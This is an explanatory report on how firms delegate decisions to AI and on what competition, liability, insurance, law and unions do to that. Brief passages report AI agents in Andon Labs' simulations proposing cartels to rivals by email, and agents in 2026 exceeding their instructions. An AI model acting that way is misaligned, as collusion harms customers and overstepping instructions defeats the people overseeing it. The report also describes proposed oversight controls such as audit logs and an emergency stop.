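Lenders let software approve and reject loan applications long before chatbots existed. Typically, managers set two score thresholds, and a program scores each application, accepts those above the higher threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest, a minority, to a person.

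The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed financial firms about AI in 2024. Three quarters of the firms used it. Of the uses they reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The regulators had no commercial interest in the results, but firms have an obvious reason to appear cautious when answering a regulator.

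The 2 percent measures the share of AI uses, not decisions. Suppose an insurer has 50 uses of AI, and 49 of them help staff draft letters or find documents. If the other one prices 20,000 car insurance policies a day without human review, only 2 percent of the insurer's uses are autonomous, but AI makes nearly all of its pricing decisions. The count may also omit older scoring formulas because firms don't regard them as AI.

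Banks seem more cautious with newer systems. Chandra Kapireddy, who used to run generative AI at the US bank Truist, told Ransbotham and colleagues that he didn't think any use of them in financial services affected decisions about customers without a person involved. He also described letting systems run without a person where the risk was low. This roughly matches the earlier rule for dropping approval.

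### Hiring and shifts

Algorithmic management is already common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for a report published in 2025. It found that 90 percent of US firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79 percent in the four European countries surveyed and was 40 percent in Japan.

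These numbers are far higher than those for AI because they include ordinary software, such as a program that tracks working hours. They also don't show who has the final say. A manager may change half of the rota that the software suggests or post it unread. More than a quarter of managers said it was unclear who was accountable for a tool's decisions, and a similar share said they couldn't easily follow its logic.

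Companies can hand hiring decisions to software without intending to. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, a program ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 25 applications. Formally, the program only makes recommendations and a person chooses whom to hire, but in practice the program has rejected 475 people. To measure delegation in hiring, researchers would have to find out how many applications nobody reads, and the surveys described here don't measure this.

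### Petrol prices in Germany

Pricing offers the best evidence of what happens after firms hand over a decision. Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effects using detailed price records. They had no list of stations that had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in stations' behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

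In the 2020 version of their study, adopting the software raised margins by an average of 9 percent at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without competitors. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. An increase of 28 percent would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to slightly more than 10 cents.

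The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better or cut waste, a station with no rivals should have gained too. More likely, a price cut wins few customers when the station across the road can match it within minutes, so neither station gains much by cutting. Margins took about a year to rise, which fits the idea that the programs learned this gradually. The main weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from changes in their behaviour, which might have had other causes.

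The petrol pricing programs were narrow, and each station's owner could still set limits for them. Newer systems help set more complicated prices. Delta Air Lines told investors in July 2025 that AI helped set about 3 percent of its domestic fares, and that it wanted to reach 20 percent by the end of the year. General-purpose agents could do more than set prices. In Andon Labs' simulations, some emailed their rivals to propose a cartel, which a petrol pricing program can't do.

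### Executives and boards

Senior executives mostly use AI for advice. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it regularly, though not for long each week. Among US firms that use AI, 45 percent apply it to strategy and business development, or about 8 percent of all US firms. This could range from summarising a market report to choosing which country to enter.

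A few boards have publicly experimented with AI. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. The system can only advise, and it is unclear how much the directors rely on it.

Michael Ioffe runs Arist, a company whose AI agents interview employees, compare their answers with company data and suggest solutions to business problems. He predicts that within a few years agents will recommend most major corporate changes, including layoffs, but that "it will always be an executive who is making the final call" (Sataua, 2026, *AI could soon be telling CEOs whom to lay off*).

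Making the final decision may give executives less control than it seems to. Arist says it can gather views from thousands of employees in 72 hours, and its agents decide whom to interview and how much weight to give each answer. If an executive receives a list of 400 jobs to cut and hasn't spoken to anyone in them, she has formal authority over the cuts, but the system has much of the real authority. She could do little to check the list except ask another system or spend weeks investigating it herself, which would lose the speed she paid for. Consultants already put executives in a similar position. Ioffe argues that consultants often misdiagnose the problem, though he competes with them and so has an interest in saying this.

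### Are management layers disappearing because of AI?

The consulting firm Korn Ferry surveyed 15,000 professionals worldwide, and about 41 percent said their company had cut management layers in the past year. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) presents this as one sign of a "Great Flattening". The reasoning is plausible, because many middle managers spend their time collecting information, passing it on and coordinating people, and agents can do some of that continuously.

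But the 41 percent includes layers cut for any reason. Companies were removing managers to save money long before AI agents existed. Meta, one of Goldman's examples, had already cut management layers in 2023 during what Mark Zuckerberg called a "year of efficiency". The Census Bureau estimated that firms using AI in any business function employed only 32 percent of US workers in late 2025. This suggests that some of the companies that cut layers weren't using AI, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because Korn Ferry surveyed professionals in many countries, and professionals may be more likely to work at firms that use AI.

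The internet company Cloudflare is a stronger case. It laid off about a fifth of its staff while reporting record revenue, so falling sales can't explain the cuts. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that most of those who left were "measurers", meaning people in middle management, finance, legal work and auditing. The company was still hiring in areas it expected to grow. This pattern fits the idea that AI has made it cheaper to keep track of a business, but it also fits a company moving money from administration to growth. The only account of the reasons comes from Prince himself.

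To separate the two causes, a researcher could compare similar firms that did and didn't adopt agents, and check whether management layers disappeared before or after adoption. The remaining managers' workload would also be evidence. If AI has taken over the coordination, a manager whose team grows from eight people to fifteen should spend no more time on meetings and reports than before. If the company was only saving money, she will probably work longer hours or neglect part of the team.

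The closest evidence is a correlation in the Census data. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report job cuts because of it. Once Bonney and colleagues accounted for these two factors, workers' use of AI in individual tasks was not clearly linked to cuts. That would make sense if firms cut staff when they reorganise rather than when employees start using chatbots. The data don't distinguish managers from other workers, however. From interviews at 58 companies, all Anthropic customers, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also found that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles.

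Future cuts may have more to do with AI. Ransbotham and colleagues found that 45 percent of organisations already using agents extensively expected fewer layers of middle management. Goldman herself says the trend is still far from mainstream.

Even when AI causes a company to remove managers, the AI doesn't necessarily take over their decisions. If an AI agent sends sales figures straight to the chief executive, she may make the decisions a regional manager used to make, or leave them to the sales staff. Either way a person still decides, so the number of managers removed is a poor measure of how much authority AI has gained.

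### How far each type of decision has gone

In this table, "yes" means that at least some firms are known to work this way, however few they are.

| Decision | AI informs | AI recommends | AI acts after approval | AI acts alone | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol prices | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, at some German stations | Good on margins, indirect on which stations use it |
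| Loans and insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 2% of AI uses at UK financial firms | Fair, but counts uses instead of decisions |
| Routine purchasing | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Anthropic's office shop | Yes, with simple stock software and in Andon Labs' shops | Fair on use, weak on authority |
| Shifts and monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, where managers never change the result | Good on use, weak on authority |
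| Screening job applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes | In effect, when nobody reads low-ranked applications | Weak |
| Dismissals and layoffs | Yes | Yes, at Andon Market | Yes, at Andon Market | None known | Very weak: one case and a seller's prediction |
| Company strategy | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Only in small trials | Fair on use, very weak on influence |
| Board decisions | Yes | Unclear | None known | None known | Very weak: isolated examples |

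## How competition, liability and law affect delegation

Competition can push firms to drop human approval of AI decisions even where approval is worth its cost. Liability discourages this, because a firm normally pays for its AI agent's mistakes, and insurers have started to exclude some of them from coverage. The law requires companies to have human directors and requires a person to make some decisions about people's jobs, but no general rule stops a firm from letting AI choose its suppliers or products.

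### How one firm's choice puts pressure on its rivals

According to the competitive argument, a firm that drops human approval of AI decisions can act faster and more cheaply. It takes customers from rivals that still require approval, until those rivals drop it too. By the time anyone regrets this, the people who used to check decisions have left or are out of practice, and going back is expensive.

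Suppose two packaging suppliers compete for 1,000 orders a month, and each uses an AI agent to prepare quotes. An order earns $100 before the cost of review. Having a person approve a quote costs $20 and prevents errors that would cost the supplier $30 on average, so approval is worthwhile by the earlier rule. But approval takes half a day, and many customers accept the first reasonable quote. If only one supplier drops approval, it wins 700 of the orders.

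| | Supplier A's monthly profit | Supplier B's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Only A drops approval | $49,000 | $24,000 |
| Both drop approval | $35,000 | $35,000 |

Each supplier earns more by dropping approval, whatever the other does, but when both drop it, each earns $5,000 a month less than if both had kept it. If one supplier then restored approval alone, its monthly profit would fall from $35,000 to $24,000, before the cost of hiring and training new reviewers.

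The evidence for this argument is indirect. The delays at Anthropic while agents waited for a person show that approval can slow a firm down, but not that the firm loses customers as a result. The German petrol stations fit the argument only partly. A station with a single rival gained from pricing software only once both had it, so moving first brought no obvious advantage. But the stations had a reason to delegate even without fear of losing customers, and drivers paid more as a result.

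Fagan thinks that whether a firm can compete without any human oversight depends on technical feasibility, and that oversight will eventually erode. Nobody expects an accountant to check a calculator's sums by hand, and he thinks people will also stop checking harder tasks as machines become better at them than humans. But competition could remove oversight before AI is good enough, as in the example, where both suppliers drop approval while their agents still make costly mistakes. In other markets, oversight could last long after AI is good enough.

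### Where a slower firm can survive

The result depends heavily on how many customers care about speed. If the faster supplier won only 550 orders instead of 700, it would earn $38,500 by being the only one to drop approval, less than the $40,000 it earns by keeping approval. A half-day delay matters a lot to a customer who wants a quote for boxes, but very little to a firm choosing a factory site or a finance director. Competitive pressure to delegate is therefore strongest for small, frequent decisions, many of which a firm would delegate anyway, and weakest for the large ones where a mistake would do the most damage.

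Customers might also pay for human judgement. In the original example, suppose one supplier keeps human approval while its rival drops it. To earn as much as it would by dropping approval too, the supplier would have to charge about $37 more per order without losing any more customers. That is a large premium for packaging, though a law firm or private bank might be able to charge it. Customers would also need a way to tell careful approval from a person clicking "accept" 300 times a day.

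An insurer could change the outcome by charging more to firms that let agents act alone. In the example, an extra $13 per order would be enough to stop either supplier from dropping approval first, but once both had dropped it, the charge would have to exceed $22 before either would gain by restoring it.

A firm with a patent, a scarce licence or no close competitor is under less pressure to act quickly. This protection might not last if AI makes it cheaper for new competitors to enter the market.

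### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

The example assumes that the supplier bears the whole $30 cost of the extra errors. If its customers bore half of that and couldn't recover it, the supplier would save $20 by dropping approval and lose only $15. It would then drop approval even without a rival.

An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so anyone it harms has to sue someone else. Fagan considers a company that tells an AI system to make a profit. If a court treats the system as a tool, the company is liable for how it uses its tools. If the court treats the system as a legal agent, the company is very likely liable because the system acted within the authority the company gave it. A company might object that the system ignored explicit instructions, but the company could still be liable for supervising or training it carelessly.

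After Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it reflects the usual approach of holding companies responsible for what their software does. Nearly every US state has also adopted a law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

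The firm can try to pass its loss on to the developer, but software contracts often cap the seller's liability at roughly a year's fees. Suppose an AI agent buys $200,000 of the wrong plastic, which the firm can resell for only $50,000. With such a cap and annual fees of $12,000, the firm still loses at least $138,000.

People outside the firm may have a better claim against the developer than the firm does. In 2024 a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, which sells screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, explicitly cover software. They help people who are injured or whose property is damaged, but not a company that lost money on a bad purchase.

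Liability does little to restrain firms with few assets. A company with $100,000 in assets whose AI agent causes $5 million of harm can pay only a fiftieth of it, and its shareholders are normally not liable for the rest. A start-up with three founders and twenty agents may therefore have less reason than a large company to require human approval for the same decisions.

### What insurers cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover a loss that AI had caused because nothing excluded it. The industry calls this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out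 of AI?*). This exclusion defines generative AI broadly, as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses.

It is unclear how many insurers have adopted these exclusions, and one of the people who wrote them told Carrier Management (2026) in July that he didn't know. A lawyer interviewed for the same article expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly, but thought some would charge more for AI risks instead, because a broad exclusion makes a policy hard to sell.

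The exclusions make little difference to many management decisions, because general liability insurance pays only when a business harms someone else. It would not have covered the firm that bought the wrong plastic, whether a person or an agent placed the order.

Exclusions in other policies could affect managers more directly. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including the kind that protects directors and officers who are sued over how they ran the company. According to Carrier Management, the exclusion reportedly extends to claims about the company's own AI policies and procedures. A director accused of supervising an AI agent badly might therefore have no cover for that claim. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, reports similar wording in policies that cover employment claims, such as discrimination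 by a hiring tool. Cyber insurance has changed the least, but it mainly covers events such as data breaches and fraud.

Some insurers, by contrast, sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million of cover, including for claims arising when an AI agent makes an incorrect decision or misuses a tool. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that such policies provide $2 million to $50 million of cover, with yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

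*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had no clear public position on most combinations. Of the 461 on which they did, 53 percent offered cover, 28 percent were silent and 20 percent excluded the threat. These figures probably make cover look more common than it is, because they are based on insurers' public statements, including marketing, and the policy wording may be narrower.

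Insurers worry most about many customers making the same claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million in a typical year and hardly ever more than $20 million. If all the firms rely on one AI model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that it causes a claim at every firm, the average annual cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays $1 billion in a year when the model fails. Leung and colleagues found no product that covered this kind of accumulated loss.

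Insurers could, in principle, reward firms for keeping people involved. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, tests agents by trying to make them fail and bases its prices partly on how safe they are, according to Fortune (2025). Leung and colleagues also note that insurers covering employment claims want evidence that firms control for bias. But an insurer would have no reason to require human approval if it found that good testing or spending limits reduced losses more cheaply.

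For now, insurance probably does little to slow delegation. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that AIUC estimates more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is still in silent cover and largely unpriced. AIUC sells insurance specifically for AI, and some in the industry call such warnings overblown. If the estimate is roughly right, though, most firms pay no more for insurance when they let an agent act alone. Fenwick adds that some firms may not discover they have lost cover until they make a claim, which is too late to affect how they use AI.

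### What a board can hand over

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where an AI system can't be a director. Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* requires at least one director, and each must be "a natural person", meaning a human being. The company's business must be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. A company's founding document can give the board's powers to another person or persons, but software isn't a legal person.

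The phrase "under the direction of" lets the board leave daily business to officers, who can use software to make decisions. The board can also give many of its own powers to committees of directors, but it has to keep some, such as recommending a merger to shareholders. Directors can rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Whether an AI system can count as such an expert is unsettled, because the law again refers to a "person".

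Fagan argues that managers should be able to rely on algorithmic subordinates as they do on human ones, if they have good reason for confidence. Under this standard, if software became better at tax law than any specialist, the board would only have to make sure it stayed better, perhaps just by checking that someone had updated it. That seems too easy, because a board can't know that a system is still better than people unless someone keeps testing it, and many business decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. Katja Langenbucher, a legal scholar whom Fagan cites, thinks boards must keep some power to overrule the AI.

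Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor whether the company obeys the law. But shareholders who sue over poor monitoring must prove bad faith, which is difficult, and companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness. Fear of personal liability is therefore unlikely to stop many directors from delegating decisions to AI.

In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. Other directors can be companies, but not AI systems. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule requiring every director to be a natural person, with some exceptions, but successive governments did not bring it into force for at least a decade.

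British directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. A company's articles usually let them delegate widely, but they remain responsible for supervision. A court confirmed this in a case about the directors of Barings, the bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid enormous losses. A director who accepted every AI recommendation unread would have formal but not real authority. She would satisfy the rule that a company needs a human director, but she would probably breach her duties.

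Some legal scholars have looked for ways to create a firm with no human managers. Fagan describes Shawn Bayern's proposal to use a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of US business whose owners are called members. A person sets up an LLC, signs an agreement that requires it to do whatever an AI system decides, and then withdraws, leaving no members. Under a model law that many states use, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but the founder may be able to opt out. New York allows 180 days or another period set in the agreement. Fagan considers it uncertain whether such a firm could lawfully continue after these periods.

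He also worries that firms without identifiable owners could avoid tax and undercut those that pay it. He proposes treating the AI system as the property of whoever created it. If nobody can trace the creator, the first person to take control of the system would own it, and governments could offer bounties for doing so.

A business owner who wants AI to run her firm has little reason to try any of this, because she can remain the owner, follow the AI system's decisions and keep the profits.

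### Decisions about people

The strictest limits on delegation apply to decisions about individuals, and they vary considerably:

| Law | Must a person decide? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Yes for decisions with serious effects, but with broad exceptions that require human review on request | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, employment rules | No, but a person must oversee the system and be able to override it | Deferred to December 2027 |
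| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, for suspending or ending a worker's account or contract | Deadline for national laws was December 2, 2026 |
| Illinois employment law | No, only notice and a ban on discrimination | In force since January 2026 |
| New York City hiring law | No, only notice and a yearly bias audit | Enforced since 2023 |
| California privacy rules | No, but notice and, in many cases, a right to opt out or appeal to a person | Firms must comply from January 1, 2027 |

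Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use. The United Kingdom loosened its version in a 2025 law, which allows most automated decisions as long as people can obtain a human review.

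Despite the word "solely", a firm may not escape the rule by adding a person who approves everything. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By similar reasoning, a program's ranking of 500 job applicants might count as an automated decision about the 475 whose applications nobody reads.

The EU AI Act classes AI systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring workers as high-risk. Employers will have to tell workers about these systems and assign people with the necessary skills and authority to oversee them. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has deferred them to December 2027 or later. A separate ban on most uses of AI to infer emotions at work has applied since February 2025.

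The Platform Work Directive contains the clearest requirement for a human decision. It covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, including the self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end their account or contract. People covered by the directive can also demand an explanation and a review of other important decisions, such as a refusal to pay them. In countries that missed the December deadline for putting the directive into national law, workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

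US state laws rely more on notice. Employers in Illinois must tell people when they use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that provided for an appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

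California's privacy rules contain a useful test of whether a person is really involved in a decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who clicks "accept" without looking would fail this test, so the decision would count as automated. But the rules apply mainly to larger businesses and would probably exempt a small shop such as Andon Market.

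The dismissal at Andon Market would probably have satisfied even the European rule for platform workers, because people reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. If Luna itself had dismissed the worker for the same reasons, a court applying that rule would have had to treat the dismissal differently.

None of these laws requires firms to have a person choose their suppliers, products or advertising budgets. The laws could even encourage firms to delegate those decisions to AI first, because firms would not have to arrange notices, reviews or appeals.

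### How companies describe the risk

In 2026, AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had sometimes exceeded their instructions. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat AI models as "insider risks", like powerful employees who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it. Controls on what a model can see and do would sit outside the model, no model would be solely responsible for checking its own work, and every meaningful action would leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter.

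Nadella also writes that companies remain responsible for what AI does on their behalf, whatever assurances the model provider gives. He runs Microsoft, which sells AI, so he has an interest in telling customers that they are responsible, though his claim largely matches liability law. Microsoft also sells security software, so it could profit from the controls he recommends.

He proposes that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, which he compares to an emergency brake. This would slow work much less than having a person approve each action, so firms under competitive pressure might be more likely to keep it. But a brake works only if someone notices the problem in time, and it can't recall an order that a supplier has already shipped.

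Few large companies publicly discuss the risk of delegating too much to AI. Saeri and colleagues searched public documents, collected in early 2026, from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 types of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62 percent of the largest 1,000. Only four of the top 100 acknowledged a loss of human agency, a category that includes delegating key decisions to AI, and all four were in the information sector. None mentioned competitive races that lead to unsafe AI, although the study defines this risk in terms of AI developers and states, not ordinary firms that stop requiring human approval.

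A company can manage a risk without writing about it, so these figures don't show how many companies are careless. Some may have published more since the incidents of 2026. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies described some measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. Investors would therefore struggle to learn from these documents which decisions a company lets AI make alone, or who can stop the AI.

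## How workers' bargaining power changes

Few laws stop a firm from replacing workers with AI, so workers' jobs and pay depend largely on what they can negotiate. AI can weaken their position even at firms that don't use it, because an employer that could replace workers with AI has less reason to pay them well. Some unions have won contracts that limit how employers use AI, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) concludes that union responses are uneven and still cover only a minority of workers.

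### How the option of a machine lowers pay

Suppose a worker produces $60 an hour for a firm and could earn $20 elsewhere. Working together gains the two of them $40 an hour. If they split this equally, her wage is $40, which is the $20 she could earn elsewhere plus half of the gain. In general:

wage = outside option + worker's share × (most the firm would pay − outside option)

Without a machine, the firm would pay her at most the $60 an hour she produces. If a machine could do the same work for $30 an hour, the firm would pay her at most $30. The gain to be split would then be only $10, and her wage would fall to $25, although nobody has been replaced. If the machine costs $15 an hour, no wage suits both sides, and the job goes to the machine.

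A worker's outside option falls if other firms automate similar jobs and more people compete for the work that remains. It rises if other occupations start to pay more, as physical work does in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

| Cost of the machine per hour | Worker's outside option | Gain to split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $20 | $40 | She earns $40 |
| $30 | $20 | $10 | She earns $25 |
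| $30 | $10 | $20 | She earns $20 |
| $30 | $28 | $2 | She earns $29 |
| $30 | $35 | None | She leaves for the $35 job |
| $15 | $20 | None | The firm automates the job, and she earns $20 elsewhere |
| $15 | $10 | $5 | She earns $12.50 |

In the last row, she keeps her job only because her alternatives are so bad. Employment statistics would show no change, though her pay has fallen by more than two thirds.

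*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) studies this effect across a whole economy. Displaced workers push wages down, which reduces what firms save by automating, so they automate less. But people who still have jobs may then earn little more than the machines would cost, and consumer spending falls because of low pay rather than unemployment.

The cost of a machine that can do the same work is an upper limit on a worker's wage. In Restrepo's model, the cost of computing power sets this limit. A worker with few other employers to choose from can be paid well below it.

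A threat to automate is weaker if carrying it out is expensive. If installing the machine and reorganising the work added $12 to its hourly cost, the firm would pay workers up to $42 an hour and the wage would be $31. Some game theorists think a threat matters only if carrying it out would leave the firm better off than the deal it would otherwise get. On that view, AI can't reduce pay until it is cheaper than the workers, so a $45 machine would leave the $40 wage unchanged, whereas the formula above would lower it to $32.50.

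### Evidence that the threat matters

In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) used US survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. He found that the threat of automation lowers wages even where firms haven't adopted the technology, and that it lowers the return to experience in an occupation. The effect was larger where unions were stronger.

Under the formula, workers who get a larger share of the gain lose more when their employer has the option of a machine, though they still earn more than other workers. If a strong union wins its members 75 percent of the gain, they earn $50 an hour without the machine and $27.50 with the option of a $30 machine, a loss of $22.50. Workers who get only 25 percent go from $30 to $22.50, a loss of $7.50. The main weakness of this kind of evidence is that wages in easily automated occupations may have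 grown slowly for other reasons, such as foreign competition.

The economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu built the threat of automation into a model of booms and recessions. In an early version, *Robots or Workers?*, each firm with a vacancy can either hire a worker or adopt a robot. In a boom, when workers could normally demand more, the robot becomes a more attractive alternative and wages rise less. They argue that this helps explain why US pay grew slowly after the 2008 financial crisis even when unemployment was very low. The robot option also makes opening a vacancy more worthwhile, so the threat can create jobs in good times while holding down pay. The published version, Leduc and Liu (2024), finds that the mechanism matters a lot for explaining why employment swings so much more than wages. This evidence is indirect, because the model shows that the threat could produce the observed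 pattern but doesn't measure the threat in actual negotiations.

In practice, pay can't always fall. A union contract, a licensing rule or a firm's own pay scale may fix it, and then the firm replaces the worker instead. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) call pay above a worker's outside option a "rent" and argue that firms automate high-rent jobs first because those offer the biggest savings. Using US data from 1980 to 2016, they estimate that automation pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their outside options. Within the groups of workers most exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect to find people whose jobs paid unusually well for their skills. The loss of high-rent jobs accounts for about a fifth of the exposed groups' fall in relative pay.

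There is much less evidence about AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares several measures of which occupations are exposed to automation. Exposure correlates with lower pay in the older measures but with higher pay in newer ones designed for AI (correlations of 0.27 to 0.54). AI therefore threatens better-paid workers than earlier machines did. If their high pay is partly rent, firms have a strong reason to automate their work, but if it reflects scarce skills, they may have good alternatives. The Danish study of chatbots found no sign of a large threat effect up to 2024, but few employers could then have credibly threatened to replace an accountant with a chatbot.

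### What a strike costs the firm

Workers can also bargain together and stop work. Their leverage is what the firm loses during the stoppage compared with what they lose in wages. For example, a warehouse might take in $10,000 an hour and pay each worker $40 an hour. Its other costs are the same with or without a strike.

| Who strikes | Output that continues | Firm's loss per hour | Loss per striker |
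|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workers who do nearly everything | 0% | $6,000 | $60 |
| 30 workers, after machines take over much of the work | 70% | $1,800 | $60 |
| 5 workers who hold a bottleneck task | 0% | $9,800 | $1,960 |

If the firm has 30 workers and they strike, it loses as much per striker as before, but it still takes in $7,000 an hour and pays no wages. That $7,000 is about four fifths of what it normally has left after wages, so it can probably hold out much longer than the workers can.

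By contrast, automating the other tasks has given the five workers more bargaining power, because everything else in the warehouse depends on them. They may not keep this power, since a firm that loses $9,800 for every hour they are on strike will pay a great deal for a machine that can do their task. In the meantime, their raises do not help the other 95.

US dockworkers have long had this kind of leverage, because a few tens of thousands of people handle a large part of the country's trade. In October 2024, a strike by members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas. They returned to work after three days with an offer of a 62 percent raise over six years. The two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025.

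Strikes at Hyundai's South Korean factories show how much pressure workers can put on an employer before robots arrive. In July and August 2026, the union struck for 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the lost production at about 55,200 vehicles and the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion). The union has 39,638 members, so Hyundai lost about $700 in sales for each hour that a member was on strike. Lee's estimate of just over 1 trillion won, in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026), would make it about $300. Hyundai lost less in profit than in sales, because it saved on parts and wages and may sell some of the cars later.

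### What the contracts restrict

AI was a central issue in the Writers Guild of America (WGA) strike, which lasted nearly five months in 2023. Hollywood's actors, represented by SAG-AFTRA, struck for almost four months that year. Both unions agreed to new contracts in 2026 without striking. This table compares the terms, as set out in WGA's summary of its deal and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), with those for dockworkers and Hyundai.

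| Agreement | What it requires of employers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | They can't treat AI as a writer or make writers use it, and must disclose any AI-generated material they give them | Writers may choose to use AI if the company agrees. Whether studios can train AI on scripts is unresolved |
| Writers, 2026 | They must also tell the union if they license scripts for AI training, and discuss it on request | Nothing guarantees writers a payment |
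| Actors, 2023 | They need consent to use a digital replica of an actor, and must notify the union and bargain before using a fully synthetic performer | They can dub an actor into other languages with a replica, without consent |
| Actors, 2026 | They can't use replicas to replace strikers, need consent for dubbing from July 2027, and must pay at least the daily minimum for a replica they didn't create | They can use synthetic performers that add "significant additional value" |
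| US dockworkers, 2025 | They can't use fully automated terminals or equipment | They can add semi-automated cranes if they also add jobs |
| Hyundai, 2026 | It must share information about new technology and hire 500 production workers | The reported terms set no limit on robots |

The ban on using digital replicas of actors during a strike protects the actors' bargaining power. A strike would cost a studio much less if it could finish a film with a digital copy of its striking star. The ban applies wherever the studio needs consent for the replica and the actor could refuse to work. It covers only copies of particular actors, and separate rules on synthetics cover invented performers.

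Those rules are hard to interpret because, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". But a studio has to show that the synthetic performer adds value over both a replica of a real actor and the actor in person. If the union wins a dispute, an arbitrator can award more than the actor would have earned. Otherwise, a studio could break the rule and, if it lost, pay only what it would have paid to hire someone.

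More than 90 percent of the actors who voted approved the contract, but turnout was only about 19 percent, as Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. The actors' pay rises by 3 percent a year, compared with 7 percent in the first year of the contract that followed the 2023 strike. The writers accepted a four-year term, a year longer than usual, to get more money for their health fund, according to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*.

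All three US unions have therefore fixed their main AI terms until 2030. This protects them if AI becomes able to write a good script or run a port before then, because they made their deals while employers still needed them badly. But they can't easily reopen the terms if AI develops unexpectedly, and they may have far less leverage when they next negotiate.

### Hyundai's workers and the robots

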